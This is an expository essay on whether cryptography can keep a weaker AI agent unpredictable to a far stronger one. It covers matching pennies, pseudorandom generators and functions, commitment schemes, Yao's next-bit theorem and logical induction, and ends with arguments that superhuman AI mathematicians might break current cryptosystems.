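# Whether cryptographic hardness can keep a weaker AI unpredictable to a much stronger one

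## Prediction, secrets and randomness between unequal agents

An AI system with a million times the computing power of another may not always be able to work out what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other parties decide, explains when an agent loses by being predictable. Modern cryptography is the study of systems that stay secure while someone tries to subvert them. Its methods let an agent with little computing power make choices and keep secrets that opponents with far more apparently cannot guess.

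The stronger agent has far more computing power than the weaker one, better algorithms, or both. A predictor is any algorithm that guesses an agent's next move or secret from what the agent has shown so far. The weaker agent has strategic opacity if the stronger one cannot predict its moves or learn its private information any better than it could from prior knowledge alone.

### Matching pennies

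Matching pennies is the simplest game in which a player's only possible advantage is predicting the other's choice. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and both show their coins at once. Here the stronger agent wins a penny if the coins match, and the weaker agent wins a penny if they differ. Each cell of the table lists the stronger agent's gain first and the weaker agent's second.

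| | Weaker agent shows heads | Weaker agent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger agent shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Stronger agent shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Suppose the weaker agent shows heads 60 per cent of the time. The stronger agent can then show heads on every round, win about 60 rounds in a hundred, lose about 40, and gain about 20 pennies. Showing heads and tails equally often does not by itself protect the weaker agent, because if it simply alternates them, it loses every round to an opponent who has noticed the pattern. In general, an agent that guesses its opponent's next move correctly with probability ½ + ε gains 2ε pennies a round on average.

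In matching pennies, the weaker agent can remove the stronger agent's advantage by tossing a fair coin before each round and showing the result. The stronger agent then matches half the time whatever it does, so its expected gain is zero. The tosses contain no pattern to find, so extra computing power doesn't help. The weaker agent's expected winnings are also zero, which is a good result against a much stronger opponent. When both players toss fair coins, they are in the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

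In repeated matching pennies, a player needs one random bit per round to avoid losing to an opponent with unlimited computing power. Suppose the weaker agent has 100 random bits for a 1,000-round game, and the stronger agent knows the rule that turns those bits into moves. Only 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of moves are then possible, and the stronger agent can list them all. Each round, it predicts the move that most of the remaining sequences contain, then removes the sequences that the actual move contradicts. When the list splits evenly, each agent is equally likely to win the round, but half the list is removed, which can happen at most 100 times. When the list splits unevenly, the stronger agent wins on average. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2018) proves that a player with fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits for n rounds loses at least γ per round to this strategy.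 In the example, the weaker agent loses about 0.9 of a penny per round, which is close to losing every round.

The procedure is simple, but it needs a list of about 10³⁰ entries, and a longer seed makes the list longer. Cryptography can help answer whether the stronger agent could get the same result without the list.

An agent needs no cryptography to play matching pennies if it can toss a fresh physical coin each round where the opponent cannot see it. Computers also have physical sources of randomness. Goldwasser, Moraitaki and Pulling (2026) mention two in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning: the electrical noise of transistors and the pools of unpredictable events that operating systems collect. They add that true randomness is hard to generate in practice. Programs therefore often gather a short random seed and stretch it into a longer sequence. An agent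 may also have secrets that random choices cannot protect.

### Moves and private information

An agent may want to conceal its next move, or a fact that its opponent doesn't know, such as the cards it holds, the highest price it would pay, or how much it would lose in a fight. Game theorists call such a fact the player's type. Katz's *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography* describes a version in which each player receives a random type before the game starts, and the payoffs depend on both the types and the moves.

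In matching pennies, an agent's move need not depend on anything, so the agent can choose it on the spot. A type, meaning the agent's private information, already exists, and the agent usually wants to act on it, which can reveal it. A poker player who bets only on strong hands reveals a strong hand by betting, even if no one else can see the cards. Matching pennies has no types, so it is a clean test of unpredictable moves but a poor guide to keeping secrets.

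In 1949, Claude Shannon defined the strictest standard of secrecy for messages. An encrypted message is perfectly secret if seeing the encrypted text does not change the probability an eavesdropper assigns to any possible content. This secrecy holds even against unlimited computing power. Shannon also proved that it requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so a thousand-bit message needs a thousand-bit key. As in matching pennies, an agent needs one random bit for every bit it wants to hide. Modern cryptography began when researchers tried to avoid this requirement by seeking protection only against opponents with limited computing power.

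### The basic definitions

That limit is measured against the security parameter, n, which sets how hard a scheme is to break and is usually the length of a key or seed in bits. An algorithm, which may use random coin tosses, is efficient if its running time stays below some fixed power of n, say n² or n¹⁰, as n grows. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, points out that cryptographers deliberately apply this standard unevenly. The honest user's power of n is fixed and typically small, while the attacker may use any power. The theory has included this inequality between the parties from the start. For example, a scheme that takes n² steps to operate has to withstand attackers who take n¹⁰⁰.

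A chance of success is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial, meaning that for every constant c, the chance μ(n) is smaller than 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. The definition is this strict so that an attacker with a negligible chance on each attempt still has a negligible chance after any polynomial number of attempts.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to undo. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since no one has published an efficient way to recover the primes from their product. Formally, an efficient algorithm can compute f(x) for every input x, but given only f(x) for a random n-bit x, every efficient algorithm has a negligible chance of finding any input that gives the same output. The problem must be hard for typical inputs, because one that is hard only in rare cases would not protect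 randomly chosen keys. It is also hard only for opponents with limited computing power, since an unlimited one can try every input.

No one has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would also settle a famous open question by showing that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are slow to solve. As far as anyone knows, P might differ from NP even if one-way functions do not exist. Cryptographers therefore work from hardness assumptions, which are unproved statements that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem on typical instances. They connect a scheme to its assumption by a reduction, a proof that any algorithm that breaks the scheme could be turned into one that solves the problem. Goldreich justifies the basic assumption, that one-way functions exist, by the combined beliefs of hundreds or thousands of researchers and by the fact that it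 follows from other conjectures that specialists widely believe.

Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a sample came from. Formally, let D be an algorithm that reads a sample and outputs 0 or 1. The sources X and Y are indistinguishable if, for every efficient D, the gap between Pr(D(X) = 1) and Pr(D(Y) = 1) is negligible. X and Y may still differ greatly in ways that no efficient algorithm can detect.

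A pseudorandom generator is an efficient, deterministic procedure that stretches a random n-bit seed into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from a truly random string of the same length. With a 100-bit seed and 1,000 bits of output, at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings can occur, so an opponent with unlimited computing power would recognise the output almost at once. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that randomness depends on the observer, since the same string is fully determined for anyone who holds the seed and patternless to an efficient observer who does not.

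An equivalent definition is that, for every efficient predictor and every position i, the chance of guessing bit i correctly from bits 1 to i − 1 is at most ½ plus a negligible amount. If each bit is read as heads or tails, this describes matching pennies with a negligible ε. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that the two definitions are equivalent, and the argument that pseudorandom play resists prediction relies mainly on this theorem.

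A pseudorandom function extends the idea of a pseudorandom generator from a single string to a whole table of answers. It is a family of efficiently computable functions, one for each seed s. An efficient attacker without the seed has only a negligible advantage over guessing when trying to tell a randomly chosen member from a function whose every value came from coin tosses. This holds even if the attacker chooses inputs one after another and sees each output before choosing the next. MIT's *Lecture 5* (2026) gives a military example. Aircraft on one side share a seed, a challenger sends a number m, and a friend answers with fₛ(m). An enemy who has recorded a great many challenges and answers still cannot answer a new one. Similarly, a strategic agent can feed a description of its present situation into the function and read off its move. The opponent cannot predict what the agent will do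 in the next situation, even if the opponent arranged all the earlier ones. Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do, and the same holds for pseudorandom generators.

A computational guarantee holds only against efficient algorithms, while a statistical guarantee holds even against unlimited computing power. The fair coin and Shannon's perfect secrecy give statistical guarantees, and everything that rests on a one-way function gives a computational one.

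### Commitments, and a coin flipped by telephone

Matching pennies assumes that both players show their coins at the same time. If two agents exchange messages in turn, whoever goes second can see the other's choice and win. A commitment scheme solves this problem by acting like a sealed envelope. In the commit phase, the sender chooses a value and sends a string computed from it. In the reveal phase, the sender sends the value and any random bits used in the computation, and the receiver checks that they produce the same string.

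The envelope must be hiding and binding. It is hiding if the receiver cannot read the value early, or more exactly, if commitments to any two values are indistinguishable. It is binding if the sender cannot change the value afterwards, or more exactly, if the sender has only a negligible probability of finding valid openings of one commitment to two different values. Either property can be statistical or computational. A common construction runs the value and some random bits together through a hash function, a public procedure that scrambles any input into a short string. The random bits are essential, according to lecture notes from Stanford, because without them the receiver of a commitment to heads or tails could hash both words and see which one matches.

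Manuel Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981) gives the classic example. Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities, and want to toss a coin for the car, but neither trusts the other to toss it and report the result. In the simplest version of Blum's solution, they agree on a suitable one-way function f. Alice picks a number x and sends Bob f(x). Bob guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then reveals x, and both can see whether Bob guessed right.

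This version needs a function that hides even the last bit of x, and Blum worried that such functions might not exist. The full protocol relies on a weaker assumption. Bob multiplies two large primes, each leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product N. Alice picks a random x and sends back the remainder of x² on division by N. Each such square has four roots, two labeled +1 and two labeled −1. Anyone can quickly compute this label, called the Jacobi symbol, from a root and N. Bob guesses the label of Alice's root, and Alice reveals x.

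A toy case shows why neither can cheat. Take N = 21, the product of 3 and 7, and let Alice choose 2 and send its square, 4. The roots of 4 are 2, 5, 16 and 19. The numbers 2 and 19 have label −1, and 5 and 16 have label +1. Bob, who sees only the 4, has no way at all to tell which pair Alice chose from, because the information is not there. Now suppose Alice dislikes Bob's guess and wants to claim that she picked 5. To do so she must know roots with both labels, and then the difference 5 − 2 = 3 shares a factor with 21 and gives away one of the primes. With large primes, cheating would mean factoring N. (Bob also has to convince Alice that N has the right form. She puts 80 random challenges to him, and a bad N passes them all with probability 1 in 2⁸⁰.)

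This commitment is statistically hiding but only computationally binding. If the stronger agent plays Bob, its computing power doesn't help, because commitments to +1 and −1 look exactly alike. If the stronger agent plays Alice and can factor N, it decides who gets the car. No scheme can make both hiding and binding unconditional, because a commitment that reveals nothing about its value must also have an opening to another value, and a sender with unlimited computing power will find it. *Computational Entropy* (2019) reports that any one-way function is enough to build a statistically hiding commitment, so the weaker agent can at least choose which of the two properties will hold against unlimited computing power.

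Blum assumed that a thousand Cray-1 supercomputers working in parallel for five years could factor no more than a vanishing fraction of the products of two 80-digit primes. He added a five-year limit on taking disputes to court, because Bob could not expect the primes to stay hidden for longer.

### Why the definitions cover every efficient algorithm

All of these definitions contain the phrase "every efficient algorithm", or something equivalent, because the attacker moves after the designer has finished and can pick a method the designer never imagined. For centuries, designers did little more than check their schemes against known attacks. Katz and Lindell recount in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that people trusted the Vigenère cipher and later the Enigma machine because they looked complicated, and that analysts eventually broke all the historical ciphers. They conclude that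 a definition may make assumptions about the attacker's power but not its strategy, so a scheme is secure when "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break."

The guarantee seems to cover any predictor, however intelligent, because the definition includes every algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Within that limit, it covers a neural network that has studied the weaker agent for years and whatever a later system might design to replace it. *Foundations of Modern Cryptography* (2026), lecture notes from the National University of Singapore, goes further by also giving the attacker an advice string, a hint of polynomial length that may depend on the security parameter but not on the particular key. The hint can be the best one that exists, even if finding it would take longer than the age of the universe. This definition therefore counts only the running time of the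 finished attack, not the time or ingenuity that went into inventing it.

Kerckhoffs's principle, from the 1880s, requires a system to stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except the key and the users' random bits. The standard cryptographic model therefore already covers a stronger agent that has a full copy of the weaker agent's program, provided the copy does not include the seed.

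### Ways of being stronger

However, an AI can be "stronger" in several ways, and these threaten different parts of the guarantee. One way is to have more computing power, which lets it run the same methods for more steps. The simplest example is trying seeds one after another. The weaker agent can counter this by using a longer seed, and the extra length needed can be calculated.

Better algorithms pose a different threat from more computing power. An agent that discovers an efficient way to factor has shown that a hardness assumption is false. A longer key may then be no help, because the computation needed for the attack grows with key length about as slowly as the computation needed to use the scheme. The scheme's guarantee depends on the assumption, and although an opponent's intelligence has no effect on whether the assumption is true, a clever enough opponent may be the first to discover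 that it is false.

An agent with better information about its opponent can win without breaking the mathematics. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes that were proved secure and then implemented on smart cards. Attackers worked out the keys by measuring the cards' power consumption during the computation. The proofs were correct, but they assumed an attacker who couldn't see that information. In matching pennies, a player could gain a similar advantage from a mirror behind the opponent's chair, or from long experience of how the opponent plays after losing three rounds in a row and forgetting to toss the coin.

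People who accept every definition above can still disagree about the opening question. One view is that no efficient predictor can break the cryptography, so a weaker agent that uses it properly stays unpredictable to any opponent that could physically exist. A second view is that the hardness is only a gap in present knowledge, which a sufficiently better mathematician will close. A third is that the cryptography may well hold, but a strong predictor gets around it by observing the agent's behaviour, circumstances and hardware.

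## The view that no efficient predictor can see through cryptography

Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrew Yao developed the case for trusting the cryptography around 1982. Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, introduce it with four versions of a bet on a coin toss. In the first, the player bets before the toss. In the second, the player bets while the coin is spinning, when the laws of motion already determine how it will land. In the third, the player also has a pocket calculator, which doesn't help because the coin lands before anyone could finish the calculation. In the fourth, the player has a powerful computer that photographs the coin and works out its speed and momentum. Blum and Micali suspect that this player might win 51 per cent of the time. They conclude that randomness is relative to a model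 of computation and the computing resources available.

So far the example favours the stronger agent, since the better computer wins more often. Blum and Micali replaced the coin with a source of bits on which no efficient algorithm could gain even that one per cent, provided a certain mathematical problem is hard. Yao (1982), in *Theory and application of trapdoor functions*, described the wider project as a new information theory, concerned with the information that a feasible computation can extract.

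### Turning a predictor into a test for randomness

Suppose the weaker agent picks a short random seed, stretches it to n bits with a pseudorandom generator, and plays those bits as heads and tails in matching pennies. Suppose also that the stronger agent has a predictor that wins a share ½ + d of the rounds on average. Anyone who held this predictor could use it to test whether a string of n bits is random:

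1. Pick a round i at random from 1 to n.
2. Show the predictor bits 1 to i − 1, as if it had watched those rounds.
3. Output 1 if it guesses bit i correctly, and 0 otherwise.

If the string came from fair coin tosses, bit i is independent of the earlier bits, so the test outputs 1 with probability exactly ½. If the string came from the generator, the test outputs 1 with probability ½ + d, because the chance of a correct prediction in a randomly chosen round equals the expected share of rounds predicted correctly. The test therefore distinguishes the generator's output from random bits with advantage d.

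The test takes barely longer to run than the predictor, so an efficient predictor gives an efficient test. By definition, no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage against a pseudorandom generator. For a given generator and computing budget, cryptographers state a security bound, which is the largest advantage any test within that budget can have. The predictor's edge d cannot exceed that bound.

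If the predictor's advantage over chance is at most 2⁻⁴⁰ per round, about one in a trillion, then over a million rounds it wins at most 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁴⁰ extra rounds on average, or about one millionth of a round. Over a million such games, each with a fresh seed, it would expect to win less than one extra round in total.

A similar argument limits the chance of rare games in which the predictor wins far more rounds than usual, which an average can hide. Against fair coins, a player has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of winning at least 502,500 of a million rounds. Suppose the test plays out the whole game and outputs 1 if the predictor reaches that total. Against the generator, the probability of reaching it can be at most 2⁻⁴⁰ higher, or the test would break the bound.

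Other games work the same way. Goldreich states the general rule that a cryptographic application that is secure with truly random bits is also secure with pseudorandom ones. A poker player who wants to bluff on one in eight weak hands can read three pseudorandom bits and bluff when all three are 1. If an efficient opponent did noticeably better against this player than against one who tossed three coins, the opponent's winnings could be used to tell pseudorandom bits from random ones.

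### Yao's next-bit theorem

The argument above starts from a generator that passes every efficient test. Blum and Micali had proved that no efficient algorithm can guess the next bit of their sequence from the earlier ones, which looks like a much weaker property. Yao's theorem shows that it is enough, because any efficient test that tells the output from random bits can be turned into an efficient predictor of some next bit. A sequence that meets Blum and Micali's standard therefore has no flaw, even one spread over thousands of bits, that an efficient opponent could exploit in a different game.

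The proof uses a series of n-bit strings called hybrids. In hybrid i, the first i bits come from the generator and the rest are truly random, so hybrid 0 is entirely random and hybrid n is entirely generator output. Suppose a test's probability of outputting 1 is higher by a on hybrid n than on hybrid 0. There are n steps from hybrid 0 to hybrid n, so the average increase per step is a/n.

Each step changes only one bit from random to generated, so the test can be used to predict that bit. Given bits 1 to i − 1, the predictor tosses a coin for bit i, fills the remaining places with random bits, and runs the test. It guesses the coin's value for bit i if the test outputs 1, and the opposite value if the test outputs 0. The guess is right with probability ½ plus the amount by which the test is more likely to output 1 on hybrid i than on hybrid i − 1. For a random i, this probability averages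 ½ + a/n.

For example, a test that recognises a generator's thousand-bit outputs with an advantage of one tenth yields a predictor that is right with probability 0.5001 in a random round. The predictor's edge is a thousand times smaller than the test's, but still far from negligible. So if no efficient opponent can gain a noticeable edge in any round of matching pennies, the same bits will also pass for random in poker, in encryption and in every other efficient use.

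### From a one-way function to a generator

Many sequences look random without meeting this standard. One traditional generator multiplies the last number by a constant, adds a second constant, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. With well-chosen constants the results look random, but Blum and Micali cite a proof by Joan Plumstead that an observer can work out the sequence even when all three constants are secret.

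Their generator relies on the discrete logarithm problem. Fix a large prime p and a suitable base g. A computer can quickly find the remainder of gˣ on division by p, even when x has hundreds of digits, but no one has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover x from that remainder. The generator starts from a random x and repeats the calculation, using each remainder as the next exponent. For example, with p = 11 and g = 2, starting from x = 4 gives the chain 4, 5, 10, 1, 2, since 2⁴ leaves remainder 5, 2⁵ leaves remainder 10, and so on. Going back one place in the chain means solving a discrete logarithm. The generator keeps one bit from each number, recording whether the number is in the lower or upper half of the range, and outputs these bits in reverse order.

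The proof depends on the reversal. Someone who knows gˣ but not x can compute all the later numbers in the chain, and hence every bit that the generator would have output before it got to x. If they give those bits to a successful predictor, its guess for the next bit gives them information about x. Blum and Micali proved that anyone who can guess this bit noticeably better than a coin toss can find all of x. A predictor that wins at matching pennies could therefore be used to solve discrete logarithms.

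It matters which bit the generator keeps. Goldwasser and Micali (1982) point out in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* that the last bit of x is easy to compute from gˣ, because x is even exactly when gˣ is a perfect square modulo p, and there are fast tests for that.

Goldreich and Leonid Levin later found a bit that works for any one-way function f. The bit is whether the number of 1s in a randomly chosen set of positions in x is odd or even. Goldreich explains the proof by starting with a predictor that, given f(x) and the set, predicts this bit correctly more than three quarters of the time. To find the fifth bit of x, we run the predictor on a random set, then on the same set with position five added or removed. The two correct answers differ exactly when the fifth bit is 1. Both predictions are correct together more than half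 the time, so a majority vote over many random sets recovers the fifth bit, and the same method recovers the others. If the predictor is only slightly better than chance, the proof needs a cleverer choice of sets, because using two predictions each time doubles the error.

The founders' results still needed a special kind of one-way function. Yao extended the construction from discrete logarithms to any one-way permutation, a one-way function that shuffles the n-bit strings so that no two inputs share an output. In *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators*, Levin considered even this a very strong requirement. An ordinary one-way function may send many inputs to the same output, so its outputs may be far from evenly spread. In 1999 Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby published a construction that starts from any one-way function. It runs the function on many independent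 inputs and uses hash functions to concentrate the scattered unpredictability into a shorter, evenly spread string.

The converse is much easier to prove. A generator that doubles the length of its seed is a one-way function. Almost no string of the longer length has a seed, so anyone who could find seeds from outputs could tell outputs from random strings. The weaker agent can therefore play unpredictably against efficient opponents if some one-way function exists and it knows which one to use. It does not need discrete logarithms, or any other particular problem, to be hard.

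Working software usually generates random numbers by a faster method. Finzi and colleagues describe how the numerical library JAX encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on with a block cipher, using the seed as the key. This method requires assuming that the cipher itself is hard to break, since no proof links it to a famous problem such as factoring.

### One seed for every situation, and why experience does not help

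An agent can use a pseudorandom function to get a random-looking move for every possible situation. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build one from any pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its input. Their construction is a tree with the seed at the root. The two halves of the generator's output become the left and right branches, and each half is then the seed for two more branches. The bits of the function's input give the path through the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right. For the input 011, the path takes the left half of the generator's output, then the right half of what that produces, then the right half again. With 128-bit inputs the tree has 2¹²⁸ endpoints, far too many to write down, but reaching any one of them takes only 128 steps. The security proof is another hybrid argument. It replaces the tree with truly random strings one level at a time, and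 an attacker who could detect the overall change could also tell the generator's output from random strings.

An efficient opponent who doesn't know the seed can't learn from examples to predict the weaker agent's moves in new situations with more than a negligible advantage over chance. Suppose a learning algorithm studies many situations and the moves the function assigned to them, then predicts the move in a new situation with probability ½ + d. If the same algorithm instead studies a function whose values were each set by a coin toss, the value at a new input is independent of all the examples, so no algorithm can predict it with probability above ½. The learner therefore distinguishes the pseudorandom function from a random one with advantage d, which must be negligible if the learner is efficient. This holds even if the learner chooses the situations itself.

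The learner lacks computing power, not data. With a 128-bit seed, an opponent with unlimited computing power could usually rule out every wrong seed after observing around 140 moves. An efficient learner could watch billions of moves and do no better than guessing, even though there is a short program that predicts every move perfectly. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant brought arguments of this kind into learning theory in 1989. They proved that, if problems such as factoring are hard, no efficient algorithm can learn small Boolean formulas or finite automata from examples well enough to predict even slightly better than chance.

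These results apply only to the function's output. The stronger agent can still learn how often the weaker one bluffs and with which kinds of hands. In matching pennies, knowing such frequencies gives no advantage, since the right frequency for each side of the coin is one half and both players already know it.

### Commitments that bind even an unlimited opponent

A generator also yields a commitment scheme. Blum's coin flip depended on the arithmetic of factoring, but Naor (1991), in *Bit commitment using pseudorandomness*, needs only a generator G that stretches n bits to 3n. The protocol commits the sender to heads or tails as follows:

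1. The receiver picks a random string R of 3n bits and sends it.
2. The sender picks a random n-bit seed s and computes G(s). To commit to heads, it sends G(s) unchanged. To commit to tails, it flips the bits of G(s) wherever R has a 1, and sends the result.
3. To reveal, the sender announces heads or tails together with s, and the receiver repeats the calculation.

The commitment is hiding because the generator's output, G(s), looks random to every efficient receiver, and flipping a fixed set of bits in a random string leaves it random. If an efficient receiver could tell a commitment to heads from a commitment to tails, it could also tell G(s) from random bits.

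To cheat, the sender would need two seeds, s and t, such that G(s) equals G(t) with the flips applied. Each pair works for only one R. There are at most 2²ⁿ pairs and 2³ⁿ possible strings R, so the chance that a random R allows cheating is at most 2⁻ⁿ, or 2⁻¹²⁸ when n = 128.

The second argument doesn't limit the sender's computing power, so binding is statistical while hiding is computational. In Blum's protocol, hiding is statistical and binding is computational. When a weaker agent receives a commitment from a much stronger one, Naor's protocol lets it rely on the binding without any hardness assumption, because there is almost certainly no second opening for the stronger agent to find. When the weaker agent is the sender, its secret is only as safe as the pseudorandom generator the protocol uses.

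### Keeping every part of a secret

A coin toss is a single bit, but an opponent may be able to profit from knowing only part of a player's type, the private information that player brings to the game. Goldwasser and Micali compare the encryption of their time to covering one's face with a handkerchief. Strangers will not recognise the person, but close friends will, and anyone can see their height and hair colour. Similarly, a function may be hard to undo in general but easy to undo for messages of a special form, such as English sentences. It may also hide the message as a whole while revealing half of it.

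They therefore set a stricter standard, which covers every yes-or-no question about the message that is easy to answer for someone who can read it. Anyone can answer such a question correctly with probability p by guessing the more likely answer, where p is the probability of that answer. The encryption is secure if no efficient opponent who sees the encrypted message can do noticeably better than p on any such question. This is the computational version of strategic opacity for secrets. For example, if the message is a card drawn at random from a full pack, the guess "it is not an ace" is correct with probability 12/13, and an efficient opponent who has studied the encrypted card should still be right about 12 times in 13.

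No scheme that always encrypts a message in the same way can meet this standard. Goldwasser and Micali give the example of asking whether the encrypted text is an even number. Because the message determines the text, this is also a question about the message, and anyone who sees the text can answer it. They solve this by tossing coins during encryption, so that every message has many possible encryptions. Each 0 becomes a random perfect square in arithmetic modulo N, the product of two large primes, and each 1 becomes a random non-square with the same Jacobi symbol. The owner of the two primes can easily tell squares from non-squares. No efficient way is known for anyone else to do so, although Gauss discussed the problem as early as 1801.

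Goldwasser and Micali used the scheme to let two people play poker by telephone, a problem Robert Floyd had posed. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had proposed an earlier protocol but could not prove that it kept partial information safe, and Richard Lipton found problems with it. Assuming that factoring and telling squares from non-squares modulo a composite number are both hard, Goldwasser and Micali could prove that their protocol does not leak a single bit about a hidden card. The proof covers the encrypted cards but not what a player's betting reveals.

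### What a good but limited reasoner believes

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes what an ideal efficient predictor would do, given the limits set by the theorems above. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day as it proves more. The probabilities behave like prices in a market that no efficient trading strategy can exploit.

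Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits of π so far out that no one could compute them in time. The statement "this digit is a 7" is either true or false, but a sensible reasoner with no quick way to find the digit should give it a probability of about 10 per cent. They call a sequence of statements pseudorandom, relative to a given reasoner, if no efficient rule, even one that uses the reasoner's past probabilities, can pick out an infinite subsequence in which the statements are true more or less often than in the whole sequence. They prove that on any such sequence the inductor's probabilities converge to the overall frequency of true statements. If the statements are about heads and tails and that frequency is one half, the inductor's probabilities converge to 50 per cent, which gives it an expected payoff of zero at matching pennies.

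One of their examples groups statements into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with a single unpredictable digit of π deciding whether the statements in each block are all true or all false. A reasoner that cannot compute the digit should give each statement a probability of 50 per cent, even though that will look terrible in hindsight if a billion in a row turn out true. A weaker agent could not safely use such blocks to choose its moves, because its opponent sees the coin after every round and would know the rest of a block after the first move.

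The inductor's ignorance about π is temporary. Because π has no secret seed, the inductor eventually has time to calculate each digit, and its probability for that digit moves to 0 or 1. The theorem describes the long run and sets no limit on how slowly the probabilities converge. It supports a narrower version of the view, that even a reasoner very good at finding patterns should fall back on the base rate when no efficient method does better.

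Finzi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by measuring how much an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. They look for the shortest total description of the data, which consists of a program that runs within the time limit and the extra bits needed to specify the data given that program. The length of the program, called epiplexity, measures the structure that the observer can learn. The number of extra bits, called time-bounded entropy, measures what remains unpredictable.

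A pseudorandom generator's output provably has almost no epiplexity, the structure an efficient learner can find in it, and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy, the part that such a learner can't predict. If the output has n bits and the best efficient test distinguishes it from random bits with advantage ε, the time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε. For a million bits and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, that is within about two bits of a million. The string's ordinary entropy, which ignores computing time, is only the length of the seed, perhaps 128 bits. The generator's computation creates the rest of the unpredictability that an efficient learner faces.

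Their experiments used cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a random row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which makes repeating patterns, the models quickly learned to make the best possible predictions. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power. Under rule 30, they made no progress.

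The rule 30 result is weaker evidence than the theorem. Anyone who knows the rule can find the answer with about 3,000 cell updates, so the models failed at an easy task. A second experiment, with only eight steps of rule 30, is a closer analogy. The models learned to predict the final row as well as possible, but their predictions stayed measurably worse than the theoretical optimum when they had to work backwards to the starting row. This still shows only that one kind of learner failed on a rule that researchers believe, but have not proved, to be one-way. The cryptographic claim covers every efficient learner because it rests on a reduction.

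### The exact claim

If the generator's hardness assumption is true, and the weaker agent picks its seed at random and keeps it secret, every efficient predictor wins at most a fraction ½ + ε of the rounds, where ε is negligible in the length of the seed. The guarantee requires all of these conditions. Commitments and encrypted secrets have corresponding guarantees.

This view rests on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018) proves that if they do not, even an efficient player can beat any opponent whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The result holds for any repeated two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The winning player gradually reconstructs the opponent's few random bits from its moves, then plays the best reply.

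The view also applies only to efficient predictors. Levin notes that exposing a pseudorandom string may take something like an exhaustive search for the seed. The view requires that search to be too long for any opponent the weaker agent will actually meet, which depends on key lengths and computing budgets.

The seed has to stay secret too, because an opponent who obtains it can run the same program and win every round.

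## The view that a better mathematician will remove the hardness

Blum and Micali proved that their generator is unpredictable if discrete logarithms are hard to compute, but nobody has proved that they are hard. Every other computational guarantee also rests on an unproven assumption, and as benwr (2026) writes in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, somebody could in principle find an algorithm tomorrow that proves the assumption false.

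When a player faces an opponent of similar ability, decades of failed attacks are good evidence that the opponent has no algorithm that breaks the cryptography. They are weaker evidence when the opponent is a much better mathematician, because people of ordinary ability made those attacks and the opponent may know an algorithm that nobody else has imagined.

### Aaronson's argument from luck

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave this view its best-known recent form in *Every call*, a blog post of 27 November 2026. He writes that it would be "astonishing" good luck if all current cryptographic protocols survived the work of superhuman AI mathematicians intact. Two days earlier, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he had predicted that some of the algorithms AI systems were about to find would break cryptosystems now in use. He reasons mostly from base rates.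 AI systems had settled decades-old questions about computation that autumn, and some of the answers were faster algorithms that few experts expected. Deployed cryptography depends on many problems of the same general kind.

The claim is about all the protocols at once, which makes it easier to accept than it may sound. If deployed cryptography rested on twenty assumptions, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that all twenty would survive would be only 36 per cent. A weaker agent that wants to play unpredictably needs only one assumption to survive, as long as it is relying on that one.

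### Structure and muddle

Some hardness assumptions look much more fragile than others. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Govind Pimpale argues that the fragile ones belong to public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens. Only a few highly structured operations are known to allow this, and several have already failed, including factoring, which a large enough quantum computer could do efficiently. Pimpale suggests that any mathematical structure clean enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also be clean enough for an eavesdropper to decipher.

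One-way functions, by contrast, seem to be very common. Almost any procedure that scrambles its input thoroughly looks much harder to run backward than forward, so Pimpale thinks it would be very surprising if some trick could reverse them all. He quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who calls public-key cryptography "potentially vulnerable to more mathematically inclined aliens" but cannot imagine them breaking all symmetric ciphers, where both parties hold the same key. Cook (2026) makes the same distinction in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, using Ian Cassels's remark that cryptography is a mixture of mathematics and muddle. The cipher AES and the hash function SHA-256 are mostly muddle, while factoring, elliptic curves and lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are mostly mathematics.

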